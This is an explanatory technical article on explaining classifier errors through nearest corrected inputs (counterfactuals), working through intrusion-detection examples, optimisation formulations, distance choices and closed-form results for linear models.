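# Explaining classification errors by comparing misclassified inputs with their nearest corrected versions, in linear and multilayer models

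## What it means to explain an error by its corrected version

An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and labels each connection as normal or as some kind of attack. Many such systems rely on a classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to assign inputs to classes. Marino, Wickramasinghe and Manic (2018), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explainable AI in Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained two classifiers on a standard collection of network records and examined normal connections that the models had misclassified as denial-of-service attacks (floods of requests meant to overwhelm a machine). All of these connections had lasted zero seconds. But each record also holds counts of other connections to the same host, login information, error rates and more, and an engineer repairing the system will want to know which features led the model to misclassify the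 connection.

One way to explain a classification error is to search for the smallest change to the input's features that makes the model output the true label. The engineer then reads the changed features as the explanation of the error. For example, if a slightly longer duration and a slightly lower connection count change the model's output for a network connection from "attack" to "normal", then the original output depended on the short duration and the high count, at least for that connection.

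### Features, scores and boundaries

A feature is a number that describes the input, such as the duration of a connection or the brightness of a pixel. With two classes, a classifier can compute a single score from the features and use its sign to decide the label. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses this setting. With more classes, the classifier computes a score for each and picks the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes, so with two classes it lies where the score is zero.

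A linear classifier has a very simple score: a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Take an invented one with two features, the connection count $c$ and the duration $d$, both measured in standard deviations above or below the training average (Marino and colleagues scale their features this way too):

$$s = 0.6c - 0.8d - 1$$

A positive score means "attack". A connection with $c = 3$ and $d = -0.5$ scores $1.8 + 0.4 - 1 = 1.2$, so the model flags it. Suppose the connection was actually normal.

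A multilayer perceptron (MLP) applies several weighted sums in turn, with a nonlinear function between them. This function is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a ReLU unit that receives $c - d - 2$ is off when the count $c$ and duration $d$ are average, and it stays off if the duration is slightly shorter. When $c = 3$ and the duration is average, the unit is on, so a small change in duration changes its output. A network with such a unit can respond to short durations mainly when the count is high, which no single weighted sum can do. Within an activation region, a part of the input space where the same units stay on, the network acts as one linear model.

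### The corrected sample and the direction of the difference

The flagged connection is the misclassified sample, $x_0$. The corrected sample, $\hat{x}$, is a modified copy that the model labels correctly, as close to the original as the search can find. In the invented example, the nearest point on the boundary is $c = 2.28$, $d = 0.46$, and the model labels a point slightly past it "normal". *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* separates strong counterfactuals, which are the true nearest points across the boundary, from weak ones, which are nearby points with another label. Practical algorithms run a local search and return weak counterfactuals, so $\hat{x}$ may not be the nearest correctly labeled point.

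The explanation is the difference between the two samples, and its sign depends on the order of subtraction. The correction, $\hat{x} - x_0$, is the change the input needs, here −0.72 in count and +0.96 in duration. The deviation, $x_0 - \hat{x}$, is how the real input differs from its corrected version, here +0.72 and −0.96, meaning too many connections and too short a duration. Marino and colleagues plot the deviation. Both terms keep these meanings throughout.

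*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) explains misclassified images by subtracting a network's internal feature maps in both directions. The map before correction minus the map after it marks the regions that had supported the wrong class, and the reverse subtraction marks the regions that support the right one.

### Where the idea came from

The oldest version explains a decision by finding the most similar training example with a different label, the nearest unlike neighbour, so it needs no artificial inputs. Poché and Hervier (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, know of only one method that presented such neighbours as explanations, the KLEOR system of Cummins and Bridge, which used the name "nearest miss". These neighbours are always realistic because they are real examples, but even the nearest may be far from the input. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find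 Them* (2020) counts a neighbour as good only if it differs from the input in at most two features, and most datasets are too sparse to contain many such neighbours. The NICE algorithm, described in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025), is a compromise between real and artificial examples. It starts from the original input and copies feature values from the neighbour until the label changes.

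Security research also studies artificial inputs. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest pixel changes that would produce a different, chosen label. The search always succeeded with changes too small to see, and in one set of photographs the network labeled every altered copy "ostrich". Such inputs are now called adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that linear models are just as vulnerable, contrary to the common view that depth was the cause. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a distortion of about 0.06 per pixel reduced one linear classifier's accuracy to zero, and a network with two hidden layers needed about the same. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 still left about half the digits correctly classified, so the direction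 of a change evidently matters far more than its size.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced the word "counterfactual" to this work in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, which sought to explain automated decisions to people without disclosing the model. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year but would have granted it at £45,000. The idea draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed "if it had been so" statements using the closest possible world in which it was so. The paper uses the closest input in place of the closest world. It identifies its nearest forerunners in machine learning as Martens and Provost, who removed words from web pages until a classifier stopped labelling the pages as adult content.

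A year later, Marino and colleagues applied the attacker's optimisation problem to errors, starting from misclassified inputs and setting the target to the true class. Later work keeps this scheme and mostly refines what counts as a small change. In *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026) count changing related features together, such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure, as a smaller change than changing unrelated ones.

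### One calculation, two purposes

An attacker and an explainer can both look for the smallest change to an input that alters its label. Wachter and colleagues describe the attack as "a counterfactual by a different name", and *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent. But attackers often aim well beyond the decision boundary to get a confident wrong answer, as *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) notes, while someone who wants an explanation can stop just past it.

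Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples both change an input slightly to get a different classification, and researchers disagree about why only the first explain anything. Wachter and colleagues point to the distance measure, since attacks tend to spread tiny changes over many features, while a useful explanation changes few. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reply that some attacks change a single pixel and still explain nothing. They argue that the changed features must mean something to people, as income does and one pixel among thousands does not. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that some methods do give meaningful counterfactuals for images. He says the main difference is that an adversarial example must be misclassified relative to its true label, whereas a counterfactual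 may be classified rightly or wrongly, so a perfect classifier would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples.

When a search corrects an error, Freiesleben's criterion determines little more than whether the corrected input $\hat{x}$ counts as an adversarial example. The search ends at an input to which the model assigns the original's true label, so if the edit has not changed the true class, the model classifies $\hat{x}$ correctly and $\hat{x}$ is not an adversarial example. Faint noise that makes the model read a misclassified 9 as "9" passes this test as easily as a completed pen stroke does. Whether the correction is informative to an engineer depends on whether the edit is meaningful, as Browne and Swift argue, which favours tables of named features, such as network records, over raw pixels.

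### Why errors are a special case

Most uses of counterfactuals require someone to choose which alternative to compare the input with. A handwritten 9, for example, could be compared with its nearest 7 or its nearest 4. For a misclassified input, the true label is the target, so no choice is needed.

Searching for the true class, rather than any other class, matters when there are more than two classes. The models of Marino and colleagues sorted network traffic into normal, denial of service and probe (scanning a network for weak points). An edit that only moved a normal connection out of "denial of service" could put it in "probe", which is also wrong. If the target is the true class, every successful search ends in the correct classification. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that mistakes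 a round red postbox for a red light, but would not have done so if the postbox had been square. In medicine, the true class sometimes comes with a location. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) shows a brain scan with a tumour that a model had classed as "no tumor", a human annotation of where the tumour is, and an approximately minimal change sufficient for the class "tumor". A clinician can compare the change with the annotation.

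The method needs labelled data. It explains errors that somebody has already found, but does not detect them. A model in daily use makes predictions without correct labels to compare them with, so these must be supplied before the method can be applied. If the human label is wrong, the search will explain an error that never happened.

### Valid, faithful and plausible

A corrected sample is valid if the model gives it the right label. This is easy to check by running the model again, but small edits made after the search can easily change the label. Kuriabov and colleagues reset very small changes to zero after their search to remove clutter, and for images they then rerun the classifier to confirm that the label is still right.

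Valid counterfactuals for the same input can look very different. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained an MLP on handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. (The MLP had classified the 9 correctly, but the same point applies to errors.) It gave "7" a very high probability for all three images. One was almost indistinguishable from the original 9, another looked like an adversarial example, and the third looked much more like a real seven. Only the third is plausible in the sense used here, which is that it looks like a real member of the class. A plausible counterfactual is usually further from the original input than the nearest counterfactual because, as *Counterfactual Training* (2026) notes, it has to be further inside the target class, while the nearest one is right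 at the boundary. Delaney and colleagues find that some authors instead use "plausible" to mean close to the original input, and others to mean close to a typical member of the class. In research on language, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses the term for how convincing an explanation is to people.

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the model actually behaves, even if that behavior isn't sensible. Wachter and colleagues studied a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They searched for changes to the inputs that would bring each predicted grade to the average. When they restricted race to its two coded values, the changes for every Black student in their examples included changing race to white. Race is not a good reason for a grade, but the explanation is faithful because the model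 does depend on it. The realistic seven looks sensible but may be less faithful. The method that produced it also uses a separate model of what digits look like, so it is unclear how much of the image reflects the classifier.

A convincing but unfaithful explanation can do more harm than no explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a hypothetical judge who relies on such an explanation when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, because they cannot observe a language model's decision process directly. This is much less of a problem for a linear classifier, because anyone with the model can read its weights.

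### Three questions about a list of changed features

A list of changed features raises three questions: whether the features affect the model's decision, whether they caused the error, and whether people find the list sensible. A valid corrected sample answers only part of the first question, because it shows that the changes together flip the label but not that each one was necessary. A feature can also matter to the model without being on the list. In the law-school network, the corrections for Black students changed race and those for white students did not, although the same network made all the predictions.

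Even if changing a feature would fix the answer, the feature's original value may not have been abnormal. In the invented example, the correction changes duration most, by 0.96, yet the original duration was only half a standard deviation below average. The count was three standard deviations above average, but it changes less because its weight is smaller. A third feature with a weight of zero could be ten standard deviations from average and never appear in the correction. So when Marino and colleagues describe counts as "high" and durations as "low", they are comparing them with the model's boundary, not with ordinary traffic.

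A correction can reveal a rule the model uses but not why the model learned it, because the search holds the model fixed and edits one input. Poché and Hervier make this point about all explanations of this type. To find a rule's origin, they recommend influential examples, which are the training records whose removal would most change the model. For example, if a model flags short connections because its training data held too few short normal ones, the evidence for that is in the training data.

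A list of features can seem sensible to people without being faithful to the model. Marino and colleagues judged their explanations satisfactory because the listed features matched what an expert would expect of a denial-of-service attack, but that match is evidence about the expert's expectations as much as about the model. Researchers have seldom checked even whether people find such explanations sensible. Delaney and colleagues count more than 100 counterfactual methods and report that only about 7% had been specifically tested on users.

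## How the corrected sample is computed

Marino and colleagues define the corrected sample as the solution of an optimisation problem. For a misclassified sample $x_0$ with true class $\hat{y}$, they look for the $\hat{x}$ that solves

$$\min_{\hat{x}}\; (\hat{x}-x_0)^T Q\,(\hat{x}-x_0)$$

subject to

$$\arg\max_k\, p(y=k\mid \hat{x},w)=\hat{y} \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_{\min}\le \hat{x}\le x_{\max}.$$

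The method finds the smallest change to the misclassified input that meets two conditions. The first is that the model, whose learned parameters $w$ stay fixed, gives the true class the highest probability. The second is that every feature stays between the lowest and highest values found in the training data.

### Weights, units and limits

The matrix $Q$ determines the penalty for each change to the input. It must be symmetric and positive definite, which guarantees that every nonzero change has a positive penalty. If $Q$ is the identity matrix, the penalty is the sum of the squared changes, or the squared Euclidean distance. A larger number on the diagonal increases the penalty for changing one feature, and nonzero entries off the diagonal make the penalty for changing two features together differ from the sum of their separate penalties. For example, setting $Q$ to the inverse of the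 data's covariance matrix gives the squared Mahalanobis distance, which penalizes changes less when they follow the usual correlations between features.

Changing $Q$ can change the order of the features in the explanation of an error, even when the model stays the same. In the invented two-feature classifier, equal weights gave a correction of −0.72 in connection count and +0.96 in duration. If squared changes in duration are weighted four times as heavily, the correction becomes −1.38 in count and +0.46 in duration, so count now ranks first. Marino and colleagues leave the choice of $Q$ to the user and do not report which one they used.

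Units matter for the same reason, because a change of 1 means something different for a duration in seconds and for an error rate. Marino and colleagues avoid this problem by standardising their features. Wachter and colleagues show the effect of not scaling, using a network that predicts law students' grades. They looked for the nearest input that would give an average prediction for a student with a previous grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48.0. With raw units and Euclidean distance, the result was a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so an impossible change in the grade average counted as a small one. After scaling, the result was a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

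The range limits would have ruled out a grade average of −1.6, but they also affect which explanations can appear. Duration cannot be negative, so if a connection lasted zero seconds, the search can only increase its duration or leave it unchanged. The explanation can therefore list duration as too low, but never as too high. If a feature of a new record starts outside the training range, the search has to change it even if the model does not use it.

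Marino and colleagues write that the limits keep $\hat{x}$ inside the domain of the data, but this is true only for each feature separately, since $\hat{x}$ can still combine values that never occur together. The problem has a solution within the limits as long as the model correctly classifies at least one training example of the true class, because all training examples lie within them.

### The version solved in practice

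Deep-learning software does not easily handle the condition on the label, so Marino and colleagues move it into the objective:

$$\min_{\hat{x}}\; \alpha\, I(\hat{x},\hat{y})\, H\big(\hat{y},\,p(y\mid\hat{x},w)\big) + (\hat{x}-x_0)^T Q\,(\hat{x}-x_0),$$

with the same range limits. $H$ is the cross-entropy, which here equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true class. It is about 2.3 when that probability is 0.1 and about 0.1 when it is 0.9. The indicator $I$ is 1 while the label is wrong and 0 once it is right, and the scale factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the cross-entropy relative to the distance.

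With a large enough $\alpha$, the new problem has the same solution as the original one. Any class other than the predicted one has a probability of at most one half, so a mislabelled point always has a penalty of at least $\alpha \log 2$. Once that penalty exceeds the objective value of the smallest valid correction, no mislabelled point can be optimal.

A gradient is the direction in which a quantity rises fastest, and the search repeatedly takes small steps the other way. Marino and colleagues do not report their optimiser, step size, value of $\alpha$ or stopping rule, so the loop below fills those in with ordinary choices:

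1. Set $\hat{x}$ equal to $x_0$.
2. Run the model on $\hat{x}$. Set $I$ to 1 if the label is wrong and to 0 if it is right.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the features, treating $I$ as a constant.
4. Move $\hat{x}$ a small step against the gradient.
5. Reset any feature that has left its training range to the nearest limit.
6. Run the model again. If the label is right and $\hat{x}$ is closer to $x_0$ than any earlier correct copy, save it.
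7. Return to step 2 until a fixed number of rounds is over, then output the saved copy.

This search does not converge. Suppose that the score in the invented example is the log-odds of "attack" (the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities), with $\alpha = 10$, equal weights in the distance term and a step size of 0.1. The boundary is 1.2 from $x_0$. The second step takes $\hat{x}$ just past it, to 1.22, and the label becomes correct. The indicator then switches off the cross-entropy, leaving only the distance term, so the third step moves $\hat{x}$ back to 0.98, where the label is wrong again. After a few more rounds the search alternates between about 1.14 and 1.43. It can't converge on the correct side because the gradient of the distance term is zero only at $x_0$.

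If $\alpha$ is too small, the search converges to a sample that the model still misclassifies. With $\alpha = 1$, for example, the two terms balance at a distance of about 0.35, where the model still outputs "attack". The usual remedy is to raise the weight on the label until the search succeeds, as *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) does for a related problem.

### Why the result is an upper bound

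If the search finds a valid correction of length 1.22, the smallest correction is at most that long and may be shorter. The excess length in this example comes from the step size, and smaller steps would remove most of it. In a multilayer network, the search may also miss the smallest correction because the nearest part of the boundary lies in a direction it never tried. A linear classifier needs no search because a formula gives the nearest point directly.

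Wachter and colleagues start their search from several random points and keep the best result. *Exploring Energy Landscapes for Minimal Counterfactual Explanations* (Evangelatos, Veroni and colleagues, 2025) lists local minima and results that vary between runs among the faults of existing methods. It applies simulated annealing to security data from connected devices, sometimes accepting a worse candidate early in the search to escape a poor region. Both approaches can improve the bound, but neither proves that it is tight.

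Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, analyse classifiers that are logical formulas over yes/no features. For these classifiers, checking that a proposed correction changes the label takes time proportional to the number of features, but checking that no closer correction exists is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Finding the nearest correction is NP-hard for these classifiers, and *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* notes that exact search is generally NP-hard for neural networks too. An engineer can therefore easily confirm that a correction works, but usually has to assume that it is the nearest one.

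### Other ways to push the label

Wachter and colleagues minimise

$$\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x_0,x'),$$

where $f(x')$ is the model's output for the modified input $x'$, $y'$ is a chosen target output and $d$ is a distance. They solve this repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target. For a network that predicts diabetes risk, they set the target to 0.5, and the corrections they print score 0.51. The squared error grows on both sides of the target, so the search can settle near it instead of jumping back and forth. However, someone has to choose the target. With three classes, the true class can win with a probability of 0.4, and a target of 0.5 would then demand a larger change than the error needs.

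The DiCE method, from *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), produces several counterfactuals per input. It uses a hinge loss that falls to zero once the log-odds of the desired class reach 1, a probability of about 0.73. According to the paper, a loss that keeps pushing the predicted probability towards 1 encourages needlessly large changes. Marino and colleagues' indicator also serves to avoid such changes, but it takes effect right at the decision boundary. DiCE's corrections should therefore be slightly larger and less likely to flip back after a small edit.

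All these methods run a new search for every input. *FIMAP* (Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021; earlier called EMAP) instead trains one neural network to output the minimal perturbation for any input. It first trains another network to imitate the classifier, so it doesn't need the classifier's gradients. It then trains the perturbation network on the original inputs with flipped labels, using a loss that adds the cross-entropy with those labels to a penalty on the perturbation's size. With two classes, the flipped label of a misclassified input is its true label, so the output is a correction in the sense used here.

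On a simple two-feature dataset, training took 53.5 seconds and producing 2,000 explanations took about a hundredth of a second. LIME, a popular method that fits a small linear model around each input, took 214 seconds to produce the same number. But errors in both networks affect the perturbations. The imitation matched the classifier on 98.1% of test inputs, and the perturbations achieved the intended flip on 97.7%. This is a little worrying for a study of errors, because the inputs a classifier gets wrong may well be among those where the imitation fails to match it.

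| Method | Term that moves the label | Where that term stops acting | Distance for numerical features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marino and colleagues | Cross-entropy towards the true class | At the boundary | Quadratic, with prices in $Q$ |
| Wachter and colleagues | Squared gap to a target output | At the target | L1, scaled |
| DiCE | Hinge loss | At a probability of about 0.73 | L1, scaled |
| FIMAP | Cross-entropy towards the flipped label | Nowhere | L2 |

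### Many small changes or a few large ones

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) notes that most methods measure change with one of a family of distances called $L_p$ norms. L2 is the Euclidean distance, L1 adds up the absolute changes, and L0 counts the features that changed. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, reports that the choice of distance significantly affects the results.

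In the invented example, the search has to lower the score by 1.2. One unit of duration lowers it by 0.8, and one unit of count lowers it by 0.6.

- **L2** changes both features, by 0.96 and 0.72. Squaring makes each further unit of change in a feature dearer than the last, so it is cheaper to share the work.
- **L1** changes duration alone, by 1.5. Every unit costs the same, so the cheapest solution uses only the feature with the most effect per unit, at least until it reaches its range limit.
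- **L0** rates a change of 1.5 in duration and a change of −2 in count as equally good, because each alters one feature. A feature with a weight of 0.01 would have to move by 120 standard deviations and would still cost 1.

Wachter and colleagues found the same pattern in their law-school network. For the five students they print, every correction computed with scaled L2 changed the grade average slightly, and none computed with scaled L1 did. Their L1 distance divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median), which is less sensitive to outliers than the standard deviation. But if more than half of the records share the same value for a feature, its median absolute deviation is zero, and the formula divides by zero.

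L0, the number of changed features, best matches the everyday meaning of a short explanation, but gradient methods cannot use it directly. The count stays the same when a changed feature moves a little further, so its gradient gives the search no direction. The DiCE paper and *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) leave L0 out of their loss because it is not convex, but that can't be the whole reason, since a neural network's loss is usually not convex either. DiCE shortens the list of changes after the search by restoring the original values of numerical features that changed only slightly, one by one, until the label would flip back.

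Marino and colleagues describe their aim in one place as finding the "minimum number of modifications", which would mean minimising the L0 norm, the count of changed features. Their formula instead minimises a quadratic distance, which tends to spread the change over many features. In a linear model, if the distance penalises changes to all features equally, the formula changes every feature with a nonzero weight unless a range limit prevents it. Their results therefore indicate which features moved furthest, but not how few features would have been enough.

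### Categorical features

Some features, such as a connection's protocol or network service, can take only a fixed set of values, but gradient steps produce values outside that set. In the law-school network, race was coded 0 or 1, but the unrestricted search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0.

Marino and colleagues round $\hat{x}$ before they evaluate the indicator, so the cross-entropy term stays active until the classifier gives the right label to the rounded copy, which has an actual protocol and service. Rounding has no useful gradient, but the search does not use the indicator's gradient, so the rest of the loop can stay the same.

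Rounding ensures that the final value is a possible category, but the search still passes through values that match no category. It uses gradients at fractional values that did not appear in training, and these gradients may point in the wrong direction. The distance term also uses the unrounded values, so a value that moves by 0.4 and then rounds back adds to the distance even though the category hasn't changed. If each category has its own 0/1 column, a common coding, rounding can select two categories or none. DiCE uses this coding, adds a large penalty when the columns don't sum to 1, and picks the category with the largest value at the end.

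Wachter and colleagues avoid fractional values by running the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with race fixed at 1, then keeping the closer result. This is simple for one yes/no feature, but ten would require 1,024 runs.

None of these methods settles how a change of category compares with a numerical change. DiCE gives every change of category a distance of 1. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues also use a fixed penalty, and found that they had to weight it at about ten times the numerical penalty to stop the network from changing too many categories. In one of their examples, the correction raised a person's age from 36 to 40.5 and changed their race from Black to white. They ask which change is more substantial but don't answer. The answer depends on the weights given to the two penalties, so a list that ranks "service" above "duration" partly reflects the analyst's choice of weights.

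### From a correction to a ranked list

For a single error, the engineer lists the features in order of the absolute size of their deviation $x_0 - \hat{x}$, in standardised units, and reads the sign as "too high" or "too low". Multiplying each deviation by the feature's training standard deviation converts it back to seconds or connections. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues obtain feature weights in the same way, by reversing the sign of the perturbation. On their two-feature dataset, these weights pointed in nearly the same direction as LIME's, with an average cosine similarity of 0.936 (1 means identical directions).

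Another method takes several counterfactuals for the same input and uses the whole set to score each feature's importance. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) does this with DiCE and finds that the scores barely depend on how strongly the search favours variety, with correlations above 0.96 on all four of its datasets. The test varied only that setting, so it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold under a different weight on distance.

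Marino and colleagues average the deviations over a group of errors, such as all the normal connections that a model labelled as denial of service. Opposite deviations cancel in the average, so a feature can matter for every member of the group and still have an average near zero.

Amgoud and Cooper's theory is also relevant to these group lists. They set out nine requirements for counterfactual explanations and prove which can be met together. Methods that look for the nearest counterfactual meet five of the nine, and three of those matter here: the method always returns an explanation, the explanation contains only values that the input lacks, and putting those values into the input changes its label. Amgoud and Cooper prove that such a method cannot also guarantee either that the listed values would rule out the original label for every other input or that all inputs with the same label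 get the same explanation. Both results hold for any distance, so a better $Q$ would not remove these limits.

One example is a classifier that suggests an outing. On a freezing day, it suggests the cinema for a friend who likes reading and the mountains for one who likes skiing, so "skiing" corrects the first suggestion. On a mild day, it suggests the cinema for both, so the same change has no effect. The theorems assume that each feature has finitely many values, and they concern changing the model's label, not reaching a particular true class, so they apply only loosely to standardised durations and counts. Even so, an averaged list gives every member of a group the same explanation, and the method doesn't guarantee that it corrects them all. To find out how many it corrects, an engineer would have to add the average correction to every member and run the model again.

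## What can be proved for linear models

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the nearest corrected sample, so an engineer can skip the search. With this formula, we can also work out by hand what the engineer can and cannot learn about an error from the list of changed features.

### The nearest correction for two classes

Write the score as $s(x) = w^Tx + b$, where $w$ holds the weights of the features and $b$ is the constant. Adding a correction $\delta = \hat{x} - x_0$ to the input changes the score by $w^T\delta$. To reach the decision boundary, the correction has to cancel the whole score. Leaving the range limits aside for now, the problem is

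$$\min_{\delta}\; \delta^T Q\,\delta \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad w^T\delta = -s(x_0).$$

At the minimum, the gradient of the penalty, $2Q\delta$, has to point along $w$ or directly against it. If it pointed anywhere else, one could slide the corrected sample along the boundary and lower the penalty. So $\delta = t\,Q^{-1}w$ for some number $t$, and the condition on the score fixes $t$:

$$\delta = -\,\frac{s(x_0)}{w^TQ^{-1}w}\;Q^{-1}w.$$

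The penalty is convex (bowl-shaped), so this is the global minimum. The correction's length, in the distance that $Q$ defines, is $|s(x_0)|/\sqrt{w^TQ^{-1}w}$.

If $Q$ is the identity matrix $I$, each feature changes in proportion to its weight. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this version of the formula to attack image classifiers, and *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues, 2021) derives it for weight vectors of length 1. For the invented two-feature classifier, the formula gives the same correction as before, −0.72 in count and +0.96 in duration.

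The formula gives a point exactly on the boundary, where the two classes tie. Artelt and colleagues count boundary points as members of the target class, which they admit is debatable. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the correction by 1.02 to cross the boundary, which keeps the relative sizes of the changes the same.

### Every error of one kind gets the same list

The formula depends on the input $x_0$ only through its score, a single number. The rest depends on the model and the distance. So if a two-class linear model flags a thousand normal connections as attacks, all thousand corrections change the same features in the same proportions and differ only in length. The corrections for attacks that the model misses change those features in the same proportions but with the signs reversed.

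Correctly flagged attacks get the same list. The smallest change that would make the model classify a real attack as "normal" has the same direction as the correction for a false alarm. The proportions in the list therefore describe the model and are not specific to errors.

In a linear model, adding a group's average correction to every member lowers each member's score by the group's average score. For three false alarms with scores of 1, 2 and 6, each score falls by 3, which fixes the first two and leaves the third wrong.

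Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, treat the same fact as a security problem, asking how many nearest counterfactuals an outsider needs to reconstruct a hidden two-class linear model. They prove that one is enough for a smooth distance such as the Euclidean distance. The correction gives the direction of $w$, and the corrected sample lies on the boundary, which fixes $b$. The overall scale of the weights stays unknown, but it doesn't affect any label. With L1, their bound is one more than the number of features. The result assumes that features can take any value. Under that assumption, an engineer who has seen one Euclidean correction learns nothing more about the boundary from the other 999.

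Artelt and colleagues describe nearest counterfactuals as increasingly unstable in high dimensions, which seems to contradict this. They add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of an input's $d$ features and compare the corrected samples before and after. The expected squared distance between the two samples is $d - 1$, but they differ mainly because the inputs do. The expected squared distance between the two corrections, meaning the changes that turn each input into its corrected sample, is only 1 for any $d$, and both corrections lie along the same line.

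### Several classes

With more than two classes, each class $k$ has a score $s_k(x) = w_k^Tx + b_k$, and a corrected input must score higher for the true class than for any other. Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, write this requirement as one linear condition per competing class. Finding the nearest corrected input is then a convex quadratic program for Euclidean distance and a linear program for L1 distance. Standard solvers can efficiently find the exact optimum of both, which they cannot do in general for multilayer networks.

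Often the only rival that matters is the class $p$ that the model wrongly chose. The correction towards the true class $t$ is then

$$\delta = \frac{s_p(x_0)-s_t(x_0)}{v^TQ^{-1}v}\;Q^{-1}v, \qquad v = w_t - w_p.$$

The difference of two weight vectors replaces $w$. With $Q = I$, the correction leaves a feature unchanged if it has the same weight for both classes, however large that weight is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use a similar formula, but they target the nearest other class, which may also be wrong when the input is misclassified.

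A third class can add a feature to the correction that has no weight in the score for either the true class or the predicted one. Suppose a model scores a connection with count $c$ and duration $d$ as $c$ for "denial of service", 0 for "normal" and $1 - d - c$ for "probe". A normal connection with $c = 2$ and $d = 0$ scores 2, 0 and −1, so the model labels it "denial of service". Lowering the count by 2 brings the first two scores level at 0, but it also raises the score for "probe" to 1, so the model labels the connection "probe". The nearest point where no other class scores higher than "normal" is $c = 0$, $d = 1$. The correction is therefore −2 in count and +1 in duration, although duration affects only the score for "probe".

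Another normal connection, with $c = 2$ and $d = 3$, also gets the label "denial of service". When its count falls to 0, the score for "probe" is only −2, so changing the count is enough. The two errors are of the same kind but have different lists. When two rival classes both constrain the correction, it combines two difference vectors in proportions that depend on the input.

Marino and colleagues trained their linear model on three classes and applied range limits, so its errors need not all share one list. Their summaries fit the two-class prediction only partly. Login success reverses as expected, being too low for normal connections that their models labelled as denial of service and too high for attacks labelled as normal. But error rates appear only in the summary for the missed attacks. A range limit may be the reason, because the search cannot lower the error rate of a normal connection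 that has no errors. The third class may also contribute.

### Where the score came from and where it is cheapest to reduce

An example is a two-class model with three standardised features: duration, connection count and error rate. Its weights are $w = (-1, 2, 2)$, its constant is 0, and a positive score means "attack". A normal connection with $x_0 = (-1, 1, 0)$ is short, with a high connection count and an average error rate. Its score is $1 + 2 + 0 = 3$, so the model wrongly flags it as an attack.

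The squared weights add up to 9. With $Q = I$, the correction is $-\tfrac{3}{9}w = (\tfrac13, -\tfrac23, -\tfrac23)$, and its length is 1.

A feature's contribution is $w_ix_i$, the part of the score it supplies. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows that a standard form of SHAP, a widely used method for dividing a model's output among its features, gives exactly these products in a linear problem where every feature averages zero.

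| | Duration | Connection count | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Value in the flagged connection | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution to the score | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Correction with $Q = I$ | +1/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| Score that this change removes | 1/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |

The error rate was exactly average and contributed nothing to the score, yet its change is tied for the largest. An engineer who plots the deviation, $x_0 - \hat{x}$, will see +2/3 for the error rate and may wrongly conclude that it was too high.

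A second normal connection has average duration, average count and an error rate of 1.5. Its score is also 3, but all of it comes from the error rate. Its correction is identical to the first connection's, even though the contributions to the two scores differ.

Both measures are valid. Contributions show how each feature moved the score away from that of an average connection, and they change if the reference is different, such as the average normal connection. The correction shows where small changes reduce the score most. An engineer who wants to know why the model flagged this connection and not others needs something like the contributions, though these don't supply an input that the model would classify as normal.

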